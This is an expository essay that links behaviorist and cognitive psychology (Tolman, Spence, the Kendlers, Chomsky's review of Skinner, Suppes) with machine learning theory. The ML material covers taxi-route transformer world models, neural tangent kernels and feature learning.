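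### A taxi model and its street map

For shortcuts and detours, the closest parallel to the sunburst maze is a study of taxi routes. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on rides through Manhattan. Each ride listed a starting point, a destination and turns such as north or southwest, and the models learned to predict the next turn. The training data included no street map. Some models trained on shortest routes, some on slightly imperfect ones, and some on random walks. The best model, trained on random walks, produced legal turns 99% of the time.

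Vafa and colleagues then tried to reconstruct the map that the models seemed to be following. They drew the streets that would have to exist for a model's turns to be possible, and got a tangle that looked little like Manhattan. When they forced the models to take detours, route planning broke down. They concluded that the models' internal map of the city was incoherent. The reasoning resembles Tolman's, since an animal with only a strip map gets lost when its usual path closes.

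In a 2025 follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Peter Chang and colleagues asked what a trained model carries over to a new task. A transformer that predicted planetary orbits well did not apply Newton's law of gravity when they adapted it to predict forces. In board games, models tended to treat two positions as alike if both allowed the same next moves, even when they differed in other ways. This again suggested that the models had learned to predict well without learning a good model of the world.

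Beckmann and colleagues found a map in the activations of the taxi model trained on random walks. For 99.6% of the intersections they tested, they could tell at least nine times out of ten from the activations that the taxi was there. To test whether the model uses this information, they took a taxi one move from its goal and altered the activations to represent a different intersection, also one move from the goal but in another direction. In 93% of 200 trials, the model then chose the move that would have been right from the false position. It never did so without the change, and it did so in 8% of trials when they inserted a random intersection. So the activations carry information about position, the model uses them because they carry it, and they can misrepresent the position.

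The model represents streets as well as intersections. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection and supplied a move, the representation of the correct next intersection grew most for 77% of streets and was among the five that grew most for 93%. The model also has what they call a goal compass, a representation of the direction from the taxi to its destination. With the compass removed, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant goals. So it seems to find its way mainly by choosing legal turns that point toward the goal. Although the model has a map, this resembles following the stored arrows of path integration more than planning a route.

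Beckmann and colleagues trace the impossible streets the model produces to the way it stores intersections. It represents 4,516 of them in a small part of its activation space, where most of the variation lies in 244 dimensions, so many of the representations overlap. Usually the signal for the true position is strong enough to stand out. On long rides that are still far from their goal, which make up about 0.1% of training, that signal weakens and the signal for another intersection can exceed it. The model then makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar representations, so many of these errors still produce legal turns.

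Vafa and colleagues' tests put the model in this situation. In the detour test as Beckmann and colleagues ran it, the experimenter replaces about three-quarters of the moves with the legal move to which the model assigns the lowest probability, which drives the taxi away from its goal. The model made an illegal move on about a quarter of these rides. Another test compares two routes that end at the same intersection, because a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. Of 146 pairs, 94 failed, although in all 146 the model's activations represented the correct intersection at the end of both routes. The failures arose later, as the combined rides grew long and unusual.

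When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position throughout a ride, success on the detour test rose from 63% to 72%. This supports their explanation only in part, since more than a quarter of the rides still failed. The models with the good map had also trained on random walks. In the model trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could read only 13% of intersections with the same reliability, and it failed every detour. Vafa and colleagues' verdict seems right for that model. It seems to have learned something like Tolman's strip map from a single kind of route, while the models trained on random walks learned a comprehensive map.

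Detour scores are an uncertain guide even among the models that wandered. A smaller model completed 78% of its detours, compared with 63% for the large one. But the large model was more accurate about which intersection comes next along a street (89% correct, compared with 82%), and it responded more reliably when the experimenters changed its position. The smaller model completed more detours because it lost track of its position about a third as often.

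## Generalization by similarity, from Spence's gradients to feature learning

Tolman used cognitive maps to explain how a rat could act correctly in a situation it had never met. Stimulus-response theorists explained the same ability by similarity, arguing that an animal treats a new stimulus much as it has learned to treat similar ones. A phenomenon called transposition seemed to refute them. An animal learns to choose the larger of two squares, then has to choose between that square and a still larger one. Many animals choose the new, larger square, although an animal that had learned to approach a particular square should choose the familiar one.

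Wolfgang Köhler, a founder of Gestalt psychology, studied transposition with shades of gray. *A Test of Stimulus Generalization Models* (Harris, 1967) describes how he trained chickens to choose a light gray over a dark gray and then paired the dark gray with a darker one. The chickens preferred the dark gray, although choosing it had never brought food. Köhler concluded that they had learned to choose the lighter of two grays rather than a particular shade. *Experimental Investigation of the Relation of Language to Transposition Behavior* (Kuenne, 1946) traces a similar idea to Kinnaman, who had credited monkeys with a crude general notion that the food is always in the lighter one.

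### Spence's explanation

In 1937 Kenneth Spence showed that stimulus-response theory can predict transposition without assuming that the animal grasps a relation. He assumed that reward builds a tendency to approach the rewarded stimulus, and that non-reward builds an inhibition against approaching the unrewarded one. Both spread to other stimuli, and weaken as those stimuli become less similar to the trained one. The animal approaches whichever stimulus has the greater approach tendency after the inhibition is subtracted.

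Suppose that each step in size multiplies the area of a square by 1.6, so that sizes 0, 1, 2 and 3 are squares of 100, 160, 256 and about 410 square centimeters. The experimenter rewards size 1 and never rewards size 0. If both tendencies fall off along a bell curve, and the inhibition is nine tenths as strong as the approach tendency, the net strength at size x is:

net(x) = exp(−(x − 1)²/2) − 0.9 · exp(−x²/2)

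| Size | Approach tendency | Inhibition | Net strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.14 | 0.55 | −0.41 |
| 0 (not rewarded) | 0.61 | 0.90 | −0.29 |
| 1 (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The animal should choose size 2 over size 1, although it has never seen size 2, because size 2 is farther from the unrewarded square. It should also choose size 0 over size −1, just as Köhler's chickens chose the formerly unrewarded gray. But size 3 has less net strength than size 2, so the animal should choose the smaller square from that pair. Farther out, the net strengths are all close to zero, and the animal should choose at random. An animal that had learned to pick the larger of any two squares would not switch to the smaller square or choose at random.

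The curve peaks near size 1.5, so animals should respond most strongly to a stimulus slightly beyond the one that brought reward. Harry Hanson found this in 1959 in pigeons that had learned to peck at one color of light and not at others of longer wavelength. They pecked most at a wavelength a little shorter than the rewarded one. Psychologists call this peak shift, and it supports Spence's theory, which implied it long before Hanson's experiment.

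Harris found further support with 32 rats. Half had learned to press a bar when a bright light was on and not when a dim one was, and the other half had learned the reverse. Harris then turned both lights off and stopped rewarding the rats. Near-darkness is closer to the dim light than to the bright one, so Spence's theory implies that the rats trained to press for the dim light would press more. They pressed about 75 times on average before giving up, compared with about 49 for the others.

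But the predictions depend heavily on the shape of the curves. With these bell curves, the animal chooses size 2 over size 1 only if the inhibition is more than about 0.84 times as strong as the approach tendency. If the two tendencies keep the same strengths but fall off as exp(−distance), size 1 has a net strength of 0.67 and size 2 has 0.25, so the animal chooses the familiar square. Harris reports that critics made this complaint in 1965 and doubted that anyone would soon measure enough gradients to settle which shapes to use.

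### Near and far tests

In Spence's experiment, chimpanzees learned to choose a square of 160 square centimeters over one of 256. When he offered them 100 and 160, they chose the smaller only 53.3% of the time, whereas Köhler's view implied a clear preference for it. The formula above, reversed so that the smaller square is correct, gives the two squares nearly equal strengths of 0.48 and 0.45. Other experiments found strong transposition to the next pair of sizes, and Spence's theory could also fit those results with somewhat stronger inhibition.

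Varying the distance between the training pair and the test pair provides a better test. Kuenne reviewed experiments on size discrimination in rats and chimpanzees, and in all of them transposition fell toward chance as the test pair moved from one to five steps away from the training pair. Spence's theory predicts this fall, but a theory that animals simply learn to "take the larger" does not. In a study of brightness discrimination in rats, however, transposition fell over the first three steps and then leveled off or rose.

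Kuenne tested 44 children with mental ages from three to six. Each child learned to find a toy by opening the box under the smaller of two white squares. The near test used the next pair down in size, and the far test used squares about a twentieth the area of the training pair. In the near test, nearly all the children chose the smaller square. In the far test, children with a mental age of three chose at random, with a median of five "smaller" choices in ten. Three of the 11 children with a mental age of four chose the smaller square at least nine times out of ten, as did six of the 12 with a mental age of five and all 14 with a mental age of six.

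Kuenne, who did the work at Iowa with Spence's advice, proposed that young children generalize as Spence's animals did and that words control older children's choices. The children's remarks fit this. Seventeen said during the experiment that the toy was always in the little one, or something equivalent, and all of them passed the far test. Of the 14 who stated the rule only when Kuenne asked at the end, six had passed. Three children who had just failed the far test stated the rule seconds later and did not seem to notice the discrepancy. The experiment shows two kinds of generalization that look identical in the near test, the only kind earlier researchers had given children. It doesn't show that words caused the change, because older children differ from younger ones in much besides language.

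### Evidence for a change in encoding

Spence's theory did badly on the intermediate-size problem, in which an animal must choose the middle of three sizes. Suppose that size 1 is correct, sizes 0 and 2 are incorrect, and each incorrect size carries an inhibition of 0.45. The theory then predicts that an animal given sizes 1, 2 and 3 will choose size 1, which has a net strength of 0.45, compared with 0.10 for size 2 and −0.14 for size 3. Harris describes a 1959 experiment by Gentry and colleagues in which monkeys chose the new middle size instead.

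*Multiple-pair training enhances transposition in pigeons* (2008) reports that training pigeons on several pairs of circles strengthened transposition. The usual gradients imply that this training should weaken transposition on certain test pairs.

Douglas Lawrence and Joseph DeRivera designed a more direct test in 1954. Their rats saw cards with one shade of gray above another, drawn from seven shades numbered here from 1 (lightest) to 7 (darkest). In training, the lower half was always shade 4, and the rats had to jump one way if the upper half was lighter and the other way if it was darker. A rat could therefore learn the task from the upper half alone. Suppose a test card has shade 3 above shade 1. In training, shade 3 on top had always required the "lighter" jump, so similarity to the training cards favors that jump. But the upper half of the test card is darker than the lower half,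 so the relation between them favors the other jump. On tests of this kind, the rats mostly followed the relation.

A defender of Spence can reply that Spence measured similarity on the wrong scale. If the rat's eye and brain register the contrast between the two halves, then 3 above 1 is similar to 5 above 4, since the upper half is darker in both, and an ordinary gradient predicts the jump correctly. Michael Zeiler also changed the scale in his 1963 theory of the intermediate-size problem, in which the animal learns how large the correct stimulus is relative to a running average of the sizes it has seen. Similarity remains a good explanation in both cases if the stimulus is suitably encoded. The experiments don't show whether the animal has this encoding from the start or learns it.

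Howard and Tracy Kendler's work on reversal shifts suggested that people acquire it. Their stimuli varied in two ways, such as size and color. Suppose large is correct at first, whether black or white. Small then becomes correct in a reversal shift, and black in a nonreversal shift. On a theory like Spence's, the reversal should be harder because the learner has to change its response to all four stimuli. After a nonreversal shift, it already responds correctly to two of them, choosing the large black one and avoiding the small white one.

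Rats did find the reversal harder. College students found it easier, and the share of children who behaved like adults rose with age. Kendler and Kendler (1962), in *Vertical and Horizontal Processes in Problem Solving*, explained the difference by an inner response that comes between the stimulus and the choice. In their theory, an adult first responds inwardly to the object's size, perhaps by silently naming it, and this response produces a cue linked to the choice. A reversal changes only the link from the cue to the choice, whereas a shift to color requires a new inner response. This was still a stimulus-response theory, built like Hull's chains of inner responses, but it implied that adults also learn a way of encoding the stimuli, which they can keep using after the rule changes.

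One weakness of this design is that after a reversal the learner still sees stimuli with a history of reward and non-reward. Other experiments avoid this by introducing entirely new shapes and colors. A learner for whom color used to matter then usually learns another color problem faster than a shape problem, and this is true of rats and monkeys as well as people. Spence's theory can't explain this, because the new colors have no history. The theory also implies, as the review *The rat's not for turning* points out, that animals should learn about a formerly irrelevant stimulus at least as fast as about a neutral one, but they often learn more slowly.

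### Spence's formula as a kernel machine

Machine learning has a name for the kind of formula Spence used. A kernel machine is a function of the form:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

The xᵢ are the training examples, K is a fixed measure of how similar two inputs are, and αᵢ is how much example i raises or lowers the output. In the formula for the squares, K(x, x′) is exp(−(x − x′)²/2), the rewarded square has α = 1, and the unrewarded one has α = −0.9. K is Spence's gradient, and learning changes only the α's.

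Much depends on the choice of K. If K(x, x′) is x times x′, the same two α's give f(x) = x, so the larger square gets the higher output however far the test sizes are from the training sizes. A learner that encoded size this way could therefore pass Kuenne's far test by similarity alone, with no concept of a relation. For the rats on the jumping stand, suppose that the similarity between two cards is the similarity of their upper halves multiplied by the similarity of their lower halves. Every training card had the same lower half, so the lower half of a test card can change the size of the kernel machine's output but not its sign. More training on the same cards would never lead it to compare the two halves.

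### The neural tangent kernel

Spence had to guess K. For a neural network, theorists can calculate it. Suppose that the network's output on a training example x′ is too low. Gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to how much that parameter raises the output on x′. The same change in the parameters also alters the output on some other input x, by an amount proportional to:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

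Here ∇f(x) is the list of slopes of the output on x, one per parameter, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The sum, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how much training on one input changes the output on another, which is what a psychologist measures in a test of generalization.

If K stayed the same throughout training, the sum of all the steps would make the network's output equal to its starting output plus Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where αᵢ is the total of the corrections made on example i. The network would be a kernel machine, and a version of Spence's theory would be exactly true of it. The only difference is that each correction depends on the error in the network's whole output, whereas Spence let each stimulus gain strength regardless of the others. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a learning rule for psychology that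 was closer to the network's.

Arthur Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that K does stay fixed in a certain limit. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) explains this limit in terms of a network's width, the number of units in each hidden layer. As width grows, engineers have to shrink the starting weights to keep the activations from exploding, and they usually shrink them in proportion to 1/√width. In a very wide network scaled this way, the individual weights and hidden activations hardly change during training, but the tiny changes together change the output a great deal. Theorists call this the lazy regime. They can often use such a network's architecture and the structure of the data to predict how accurate it will be on new data.

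If the final layer's weights shrink in proportion to 1/width instead, the other weights have to move further to produce the same output, and the hidden activations change. This is feature learning, and theorists call the regime rich. Researchers disagree about the full definition of feature learning, but Simon and colleagues report general agreement that it requires at least a change in hidden activations on a given input. The difference also appears in small networks. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. With a small multiplier on its output, the larger network's weights grew and gathered around the three directions the smaller network used. With a large multiplier, the weights barely moved, although the errors still shrank.

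### A network that learns which dimension matters

A network with only four parameters is enough to show both regimes and to connect them with the Kendlers' experiments. Let s be 1 for a large object and −1 for a small one, and let c be 1 for black and −1 for white. The hidden activations are u₁s and u₂c, and the output is:

f = a₁u₁s + a₂u₂c

Its neural tangent kernel works out to:

K = (a₁² + u₁²) ss′ + (a₂² + u₂²) cc′

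Suppose that all four parameters start at 0.1. Size and color then each have a coefficient of 0.02. For a large black object and a large white one, the two terms cancel and K is 0, so training on one does not change the output on the other. If we then train the network to output 1 for large objects and −1 for small ones, a₁ and u₁ both grow to about 1, while the other two parameters hardly move. The coefficient for size is now about 2, a hundred times the one for color. Further training on a large black object will change the output on a large white one almost as much as on the black one itself, which means the network has learned to treat objects of the same size as similar.

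Suppose instead that all four parameters start at 10 and we subtract the starting output, so the network's output again starts at 0. To learn the same task, a₁ and u₁ only have to rise to about 10.05. The coefficient for size goes from 200 to 202, and the one for color stays at 200. This network gives the same correct answers, but its measure of similarity barely changes.

We can test both networks on the Kendlers' shifts by assuming that a learner keeps its encoding, u₁ and u₂, and relearns only a₁ and a₂. If the encoding weights size and color equally, gradient descent takes equally long to get every choice right after either shift, but it makes only half as many errors after the nonreversal shift, which resembles the results for rats. With u₁ at 1 and u₂ at 0.1, the nonreversal shift takes between four and five times as long as the reversal shift, which resembles the results for college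 students.

The assumption matters because if training adjusts all four parameters after a reversal, a₁ and u₁ start out equal and shrink together toward zero, where the slopes vanish and learning stalls. A network can therefore learn a useful encoding and still be slow to learn a reversal. When Raijmakers and colleagues trained layered networks on shift problems in 1996, the networks behaved like young children rather than adults.

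Sirois and Shultz (1997), in *A neural network model of discrimination shifts*, replied that shift problems are linear, meaning that a weighted sum of the inputs solves them, and that layered networks were the wrong choice. Sirois and Shultz (1998), in *Neural network modeling of developmental effects in discrimination shifts*, then reproduced the main findings with networks that add hidden units as they learn, and argued that these did better than the existing psychological theories. In this line of work, adults differ from preschoolers because they in effect practice the same problem more, which *Neural Network Models of Discrimination Shifts* calls spontaneous overtraining. If that is right, the Kendlers' results are weaker evidence of a change in encoding than they first appear, and the case for such a change depends more on the experiments with entirely new stimuli.

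### A proved difference in the number of examples

The four-parameter network's task does not require feature learning, since a fixed kernel can also learn to respond to size. For some tasks, though, mathematicians have proved that a fixed kernel needs far more examples than a network that learns features. A simple case is a parity rule on two hidden bits. Each input is a string of d numbers, each 1 or −1 at random. The right answer is the product of two of the numbers, so it is 1 if they match and −1 if they differ. This is the earlier two-lamp task with the labels changed, except that the input does not indicate which two of the d lamps matter.

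There are M = d(d − 1)/2 pairs, and so M possible rules. Any two of these rules agree on exactly half of all inputs, which makes them orthogonal, like perpendicular directions in a space of many dimensions. After n examples, a kernel machine's output is always some mixture of the n functions K(x, x₁), …, K(x, xₙ), so it lies in a space of at most n dimensions. A space that small can't come close to many more than n perpendicular directions. More exactly, the average squared error over all M rules is at least:

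1 − n/M

A learner that always answers 0 has a squared error of 1. If d is 1,000, there are 499,500 rules, so after 10,000 examples the kernel machine's average error is still at least 0.98. It needs about 250,000 examples to reach 0.5. The bound holds for any kernel, as long as the kernel and the training inputs are chosen without knowledge of the rule.

Margalit Glasgow proved in 2023 that a two-layer network can learn such a rule with far fewer examples than the kernel when d is large. The number the network needs grows like d times a power of log d, while the number the kernel needs grows like d². The proof covers a standard network with both layers trained by a standard form of gradient descent, and the network's error rate goes to zero as d grows. The network learns the rule by first finding the two relevant inputs and then strengthening the hidden units that respond to them.

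The comparison has limits. Glasgow's theorem is about the number of wrong answers, while the kernel bound above is about squared error. But Colin Wei and colleagues had proved in 2019 that the neural tangent kernel also needs about d² examples to classify correctly in a related problem, in which a network with a penalty on large weights needs about d. Both theorems describe how the number of examples grows with d, not how many are needed for a particular d. Gradient descent also becomes too slow to find the hidden rule when the answer depends on many of the bits. And the kernel fails only because it has to allow for every pair. A kernel that used only the product of the right two numbers would learn the rule from a single example.

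Simon and colleagues cite similar proofs for inputs drawn from a bell curve and for answers that depend on only a few directions in the input. They also note that fixed-kernel theory often overestimates how much data real networks need. Still, recent evidence suggests that fine-tuning, in which engineers train an existing language model further on a narrower task, happens close to the lazy regime. A theory of fixed similarities may therefore be nearly right for fine-tuning, though the similarities come from earlier training that did change the network's representations.

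### What current theory describes inside a network

Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. They expect it to predict aggregate quantities, as the physics of gases predicts pressure without following each molecule. Some of these quantities concern hidden representations. For example, toward the end of training, an image classifier tends to give all images of one class nearly the same activations in its last hidden layer. The classes' average activations also end up equally far apart, so the averages for three classes form an equilateral triangle and those for four form a regular tetrahedron. Theorists call this neural collapse and can derive it from the usual loss and a small penalty on large weights.

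After training, a network's first-layer weights tend to be largest for the input directions that most affect the output. A simple formula often predicts those directions well, though Simon and colleagues describe it as inexact and only partly explained.

The clusters in neural collapse meet the definition of an internal representation. The position of an activation carries information about the class, later computation uses that information, and it can be wrong, as when the activation for a dog lands in the cat cluster. But the tetrahedron is the same whether the four classes are animals or letters of the alphabet, so we can't learn from it how the network tells a dog from a cat. So neural collapse is a theory about representations, but not a representation-level theory as this report uses the term, because it doesn't explain any particular answer by what the activations represent.

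Critics of learning mechanics have similarly objected that it leaves out the algorithms particular networks learn, so nobody could use it to audit a given model even if it succeeded completely. They add that it has so far produced little of practical use beyond rules for choosing training settings on small networks and carrying them over to large ones. The objection about algorithms seems right about most of the results, and Simon and colleagues largely concede it. They compare their theory to physics and the study of learned mechanisms to biology, and accept that their theory is too low-level to answer questions of meaning by itself.

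A general theory of learning can bear on a specific algorithm, however. After researchers found that networks do clock arithmetic with rotations, theorists studied mathematically why training leads to features of that kind. The theory was relevant to this algorithm only because researchers had first found it by examining a network's internals.

### How far the parallel goes

Spence's theory and a sufficiently wide network in the lazy regime are both kernel machines. In both fields, researchers found that a fixed measure of similarity was not enough and turned to theories in which learning changes the measure. Psychologists had to infer this change from how quickly people and animals learned a second problem, and another explanation, such as extra practice, was usually available. Network theorists can observe the change directly by computing K before and after training.

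The parallel doesn't extend to cognitive psychology as a whole. A theory in which similarity changes with training is closer to the Kendlers' than to Tolman's. The Kendlers treated their inner responses as links in a chain, and K can likewise change without anyone saying what the hidden activations stand for. An input-output theorist could measure K from outside by training a copy of the network for one step on a single input and recording how its outputs on other inputs change. But feature learning rules out the assumption that one such measurement, made before training, will predict how the network generalizes afterward.

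## The argument from language

Because feature learning makes similarity depend on experience, it can explain more generalization than Spence's fixed gradients could. Many critics of behaviorism thought that language would defeat even an improved theory of this kind, since people constantly say and understand sentences they have never met before. Their arguments support three different claims:

- **The structure claim:** using language requires internal states that are not themselves stimuli or responses.
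- **The rules claim:** these states encode rules, which apply to every word or phrase of a given kind, however little it resembles familiar ones.
- **The innateness claim:** much of this structure is inborn.

One can accept the structure claim and reject the other two.

### Lashley on the order of words

Behaviorists explained sequences of movements by saying that the sensations from one movement trigger the next. A rat could run a familiar maze this way, since each correct turn brings it to the next choice point. Karl Lashley, a neuropsychologist who had once worked with Watson, argued in a 1948 talk that speech can't work like this. He published the talk in 1951 as *The Problem of Serial Order in Behavior*.

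One difficulty is that the same sound can precede many different words. Lashley composed a sentence in which the sound "right" occurs six times, spelled wright, right, rite or write, with a different word after it each time, so the sound alone can't determine what comes next. Related words may also be far apart. In *The Comparative Psychology of Serially Organized Behavior* (2010), Terrace illustrates this with a sentence about a girl who was at an ice cream store, wore a blue uniform and won a race. A listener knows that the girl won, even when "uniform" comes directly before "won".

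Lashley also pointed to speed and errors. A musician may make sixteen finger movements a second, which leaves too little time for the sensation from one to set off the next. A typist who writes "lokk" for "look" has remembered to double a letter but doubled the wrong one. Someone who says "our queer old dean" for "our dear old queen" has used a sound from the last word too early, so that word must already have been active in some form.

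Wayne Wickelgren offered the best reply in 1969. He proposed that the brain has no single unit for the sound t, but separate units for t between s and r, t between a and e, and so on. Each unit in a word then has a definite successor, so a chain of associations can produce the word in the right order. If the links run directly between units in the brain, speed is no objection either. The reply works fairly well within words, but it doesn't help with the girl and the race, because a speaker can put any number of words between a subject and its verb. Wickelgren's units are also internal states, not observable stimuli or responses, so he kept association but accepted the structure claim.

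The problem also arises outside language. Terrace describes monkeys that learned to touch seven photographs in a fixed order, although the photographs changed places on the screen at every trial and a guess would succeed only about once in 5,040 attempts. He argues that the monkeys learned each item's position in the list, not just which item follows which.

### Invented words

A child who says "dogs" may have memorized the word without knowing how to form plurals. In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), Jean Berko avoided this problem by inventing words. She showed each child a picture of a birdlike animal and called it a wug, then showed two of them and asked the child to finish the sentence "There are two ____." Other cards tested past tenses, possessives and other endings. Berko chose which endings to test by starting from the thousand most common words in first-graders'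 vocabulary. She tested 61 first-graders, aged five and a half to seven, and a smaller group of preschoolers.

| Expected answer | Preschool | First grade |
|---|---|---|
| wugs | 76% | 97% |
| glasses (a real word) | 75% | 99% |
| gutches | 28% | 38% |
| ricked | 73% | 73% |
| motted | 32% | 33% |

No child had heard "wugs" before, so memory for whole words can't explain the answers. But a stimulus-response theorist can explain them by similarity, because "wug" sounds like "bug", "rug" and "mug", and the child has learned to add the same ending to all three. Skinner explained new phrases in a related way. A child who has said "the boy's gun" and "the boy's shoe" acquires the frame "the boy's ____", and can then say "the boy's bicycle" when the boy gets one.

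The results for "gutch" are more informative. Nearly all the first-graders could say "glasses", but only 38% extended the ending to "gutch". Berko's explanation was that the children had a simpler rule than adults and added an s or z sound unless the word already ended in a similar sound. A theorist of similarity would reply that children know few plurals like "glasses", so they have few familiar words from which to extend the longer ending to "gutch". Both explanations fit the results, so the experiment shows that children generalize but not whether they do so by rule, because most of the invented words resembled real ones that take the same ending. Many of the adults Berko tested gave "glang" or "glung" as the past tense of "gling", which looks more like analogy with "sang" and "stung" than like a rule.

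### Chomsky's objections to Skinner's vocabulary

Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* (1957) applied terms from his work with rats and pigeons to human speech. *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (Chomsky, 1959) is mostly about whether these terms still mean anything when Skinner applies them to speech, though it is famous for defending innate grammar.

In the laboratory, the terms "stimulus", "response" and "reinforcer" have clear meanings. For instance, a stimulus can be a light that comes on when pressing a bar will bring food, a response is a recorded press, and a reinforcer is the food pellet. In his earlier book, Skinner counted events as stimuli and responses only if experiments had revealed a lawful relation between them. Chomsky argued that Skinner's theory covers almost no speech under these strict definitions, and that under looser ones it only restates what everyone already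 says about wanting, believing and meaning.

Chomsky's main example is a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner would say that subtle properties of the painting control the response. But the person might instead have said that it clashes with the wallpaper, that it hangs too low, or "Remember our camping trip last summer?" For each remark, Skinner could name some other property as the stimulus. Nobody can identify that property until the person speaks, so the theory can't predict what the person will say. Names are also a problem for the theory, because Chomsky had often said "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" without ever having been in the presence of either.

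The term "response" is no better. Skinner measured the strength of a response partly by its speed, loudness and repetition. Chomsky pointed out that an art lover who wants to impress a painting's owner may do better to look at the painting silently and then murmur "beautiful" than to shriek the word immediately and repeatedly.

Chomsky's objection to "reinforcement" is probably his most damaging. In Skinner's examples, children reinforce themselves by imitating airplanes, and writers are reinforced by readers who will live centuries later. The reinforcing event can happen when the speaker is absent, and sometimes it needn't happen at all. Chomsky concluded that saying Y reinforces someone had come to mean only that the person wants or likes Y. The meaning of "deprivation" had loosened in the same way. An experimenter can measure it as hours without food, but we know that a diner who says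 "Pass the salt" is deprived of salt only because the diner asked for it.

Chomsky also cited evidence that animals learn without the usual rewards, including Blodgett's experiment on latent learning. Monkeys learned to tell objects apart when their only reward was thirty seconds of looking out of a window. Young birds become attached to whatever moving object they meet at a certain age. Immigrants' children pick up a language from other children on the street, and may speak it perfectly while their parents, who try harder, do not.

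The review spends much less space on the case for grammar. An adult reading a newspaper meets countless sentences that don't physically resemble any earlier ones, yet understands them and notices misprints. Chomsky thought that calling this "generalization" renamed the mystery without explaining it. He proposed that we recognize a new sentence because a grammar we have internalized generates it. A grammar here is a finite set of rules from which we can derive every sentence of the language, much as we derive theorems from axioms.

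Chomsky agreed with Skinner on the evidence thesis but rejected the observables thesis. He wrote that any investigator with no independent knowledge of the brain has only the record of inputs and responses to work from, and must try to describe how the responses depend on the inputs. He thought this dependence was far more complicated than Skinner allowed.

In his 1959 review of Skinner's *Verbal Behavior*, Chomsky was more cautious about innateness than his reputation suggests. He wrote that the child's ability to generalize might be largely innate, or might come from learning or from the maturation of the nervous system. Near the end he went a little further, arguing that human beings seem "somehow specially designed" to acquire grammars, since all normal children rapidly acquire comparable and very complicated ones. He added that nobody could yet seriously investigate the question.

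### MacCorquodale's reply

Skinner didn't answer the review. In a lecture that appears in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's extended edition of *Verbal Behavior*, he recalled that he received 55 typewritten pages from someone he had never heard of, read about half a dozen, decided that the reviewer had missed the point, and stopped. He also admitted there that he had probably shirked a responsibility, and he welcomed the reply that Kenneth MacCorquodale published in 1970 in the *Journal of the Experimental Analysis of Behavior*.

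MacCorquodale argued that Chomsky had mistaken Skinner's hypothesis for a claim of proof. Experiments had established how reinforcement and stimuli affect behavior in animals, and Skinner hypothesized that the same laws could explain speech without additional ones. Scientists often extend laws from simple cases to complicated ones where they can't yet measure everything, and a complex result is not evidence that the laws behind it are complex. MacCorquodale also complained that Chomsky spent pages refuting Hull's theory that all reinforcement reduces a drive such as hunger. Skinner rejected that theory, as Chomsky noted in passing.

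The behaviorist reply to the painting example is that several causes act on a speaker at once. The same red chair can evoke "red" from someone who has just been asked its color and "chair" from someone who has been asked what it is. The chair, the question, the audience and the speaker's history might together determine the response, even though the chair alone doesn't. Being unable to predict a particular response doesn't refute this account, just as being unable to predict where a particular leaf will land doesn't refute physics.

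The charge that reinforcement is circular also has an answer. An experimenter who finds that a food strengthens bar pressing can predict that it will also strengthen turning left in a maze. That prediction can fail, so the claim that reinforcers strengthen responses is not a tautology.

These replies defend the research program better than they defend the book. Experimenters could identify an adult's reinforcers independently in a few cases. Chomsky mentioned dozens of experiments in which, for example, people used more plural nouns when an experimenter said "good" after each one. But nobody could do this for a writer encouraged by the thought of future readers, and nobody had a record of everything a speaker had heard and what had followed each remark. Without that record, Skinner's explanations came after the fact, as Chomsky said, though this doesn't show that a theory of this form is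 false.

For a language model, much of the missing record exists. The stimulus is the text so far, the response is the next word or part of a word, and the loss measures exactly how wrong the response was. Developers can keep all the training data and every update. Chomsky's complaint that the terms lack objective meaning therefore doesn't apply. But his question about the painting remains, because a passage of text has indefinitely many properties, and the record alone doesn't show which of them led the model to its answer.

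### Mirror images and finite machines

In 1968 Thomas Bever, Jerry Fodor and Merrill Garrett tried to replace arguments about Skinner's wording with a proof. They started from the requirement that associations hold only between items in a description of the behavior itself, which they thought every associationist accepts. They considered strings of letters whose second half is the mirror image of the first, such as abba and baab. You can produce all of these strings by starting with aa or bb and adding the same letter to both ends as many times as you like.

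To state this recipe as a rule, we need a symbol for "any mirror-image string", as in:

X → aXa, X → bXb, X → aa, X → bb

X never appears in a finished string. The first letter depends on the last, the second on the second-to-last, and so on, and links between the a's and b's alone can't capture these dependencies for strings of every length. Bever, Fodor and Garrett therefore argued that anyone who has learned the pattern has learned something that associationism can't express.

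In 1969 the philosopher and psychologist Patrick Suppes published a theorem that seemed to challenge the argument from language. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads symbols one at a time. Its current state and the next symbol determine its next state. Suppes proved that for any finite automaton whose states can all be reached, there is a stimulus-response model that comes to behave exactly like it as training continues.

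Adding two long numbers is a good example. A child works from right to left and needs to know only the two digits in the current column and whether there is a 1 to carry. The automaton has two states, carry and no carry, and there are 100 possible pairs of digits, which makes 200 combinations. Treat each combination as a stimulus, and treat the digit to write together with the next carry as the response. Suppose that each time the child meets a combination and receives the right reinforcement, the correct link forms with probability 0.2 if it hasn't formed already. After k meetings, the probability that the link exists is:

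1 − 0.8^k

After 20 meetings it is about 99%. A few thousand columns of practice, spread evenly over the combinations, would teach the child to add numbers of any length, even ones far longer than those in the exercises. Stimulus-response learning can therefore generalize to new cases, which many of its critics denied.

Suppes had to assume that the learner's internal states are themselves responses, each serving as part of the next stimulus, and that training reinforces the correct state at every step. Both assumptions are reasonable if the child writes the carried 1 at the top of the next column, where a teacher can see and correct it. If the child carries the 1 mentally, the state is a response nobody observes, and a teacher who sees only the final answer can't reinforce it. Suppes and William Rottmayer later extended the approach to learners who find out only whether the final answer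 was right, but a single "right" or "wrong" gives little guidance about which internal step to change.

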